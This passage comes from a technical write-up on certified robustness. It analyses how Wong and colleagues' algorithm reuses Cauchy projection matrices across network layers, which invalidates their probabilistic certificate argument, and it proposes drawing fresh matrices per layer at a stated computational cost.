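Individual estimates can still be far off, but a final certificate computed with exact norms is valid however the weights were trained. Even a network trained against one fixed matrix would get valid certificates, though probably for few images.

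If a service issued certificates based on random estimates and used one matrix for all images, users could search for images whose norms that matrix underestimates. Drawing a new matrix for each submission would prevent this, but a user could still submit the same image repeatedly. If each certificate has up to a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts can be as high as 63%.

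### One matrix for several layers

Wong and colleagues' algorithm also reuses a matrix within a single calculation, which affects the argument for their high-probability certificate. The following analysis does not come from a published paper.

Let $C$ be the Cauchy matrix for the input term. The algorithm first calculates $C W_1^\top$ and uses it to estimate the norms for the first hidden layer. These estimates set the limits on each ReLU's input, and the limits set the slopes in the diagonal matrix $D_2$. For the second hidden layer, the algorithm passes the same sketch onward to get

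$$C\,W_1^\top D_2 W_2^\top.$$

The vectors it now measures are the columns of $W_1^\top D_2 W_2^\top$. They depend on $D_2$, and therefore on $C$.

All the units in a layer can share a matrix, because the appendix's union bound doesn't require the $N$ estimates to be independent of each other. The union bound does need a valid bound on each estimate's probability of failure, which the tail bound provides only if the vector doesn't depend on the matrix. The algorithm reuses the matrices, so the appendix's argument doesn't hold as stated. Its ten independent batches of vectors don't help unless each layer also gets new batches.

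Only some of the estimates are affected, because each matrix is still independent of the vectors it measures when it is first used. The table counts the affected and unaffected estimates for the small MNIST network.

| Hidden layer | Estimates from a new matrix | Estimates from a reused matrix |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,136 | 0 |
| Second | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| Third | 100 | 200 |

The tail bound thus covers 4,804 of the 6,572 estimates but not the other 1,768. (The count leaves out the final margins, but one backward pass for each of the nine rival classes gives these exactly.)

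Using new matrices for each layer repairs the proof. Once the algorithm has set the limits for the earlier layers, the slopes and the next layer's vectors are fixed. A matrix drawn after that is independent of them, so each estimate fails with probability at most $\delta/N$, regardless of the earlier outcomes. By the union bound, the probability that any estimate fails is at most $\delta$. If none fails, the first layer's limits are valid, which makes the second layer's relaxation valid, and so on up to the margin.

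The repair takes more computation because every new matrix must pass through all the layers between its starting point and the layer whose limits it helps estimate. For $L$ hidden layers, the number of passes through a single layer rises from $L(L+1)/2$ to $L(L+1)(L+2)/6$, a factor of $(L+2)/3$. This factor is 1.7 for the small MNIST network and 2.7 for the large one, which has six hidden layers.

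It is unclear how much the reuse matters in practice. It has the same structure as the attack in *The Cost of Compression*, where a large batch of answers determines one final vector. In the small MNIST network, 3,136 estimates determine the slopes before the matrix measures the second layer. But the attacker combines the answers to cause an error, while a network's weights are fixed before the matrix is drawn, so they can't be chosen to exploit it. The dependence is probably weak for most networks.

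Training could still favour weights for which reuse tends to lower the estimates, since every run reuses its matrices, whichever ones the algorithm draws. Wong and colleagues' error histograms don't test this, because they cover a single convolutional layer. A direct test would compare estimated and exact limits in the last hidden layer of a trained network, once with reused matrices and once with new ones.
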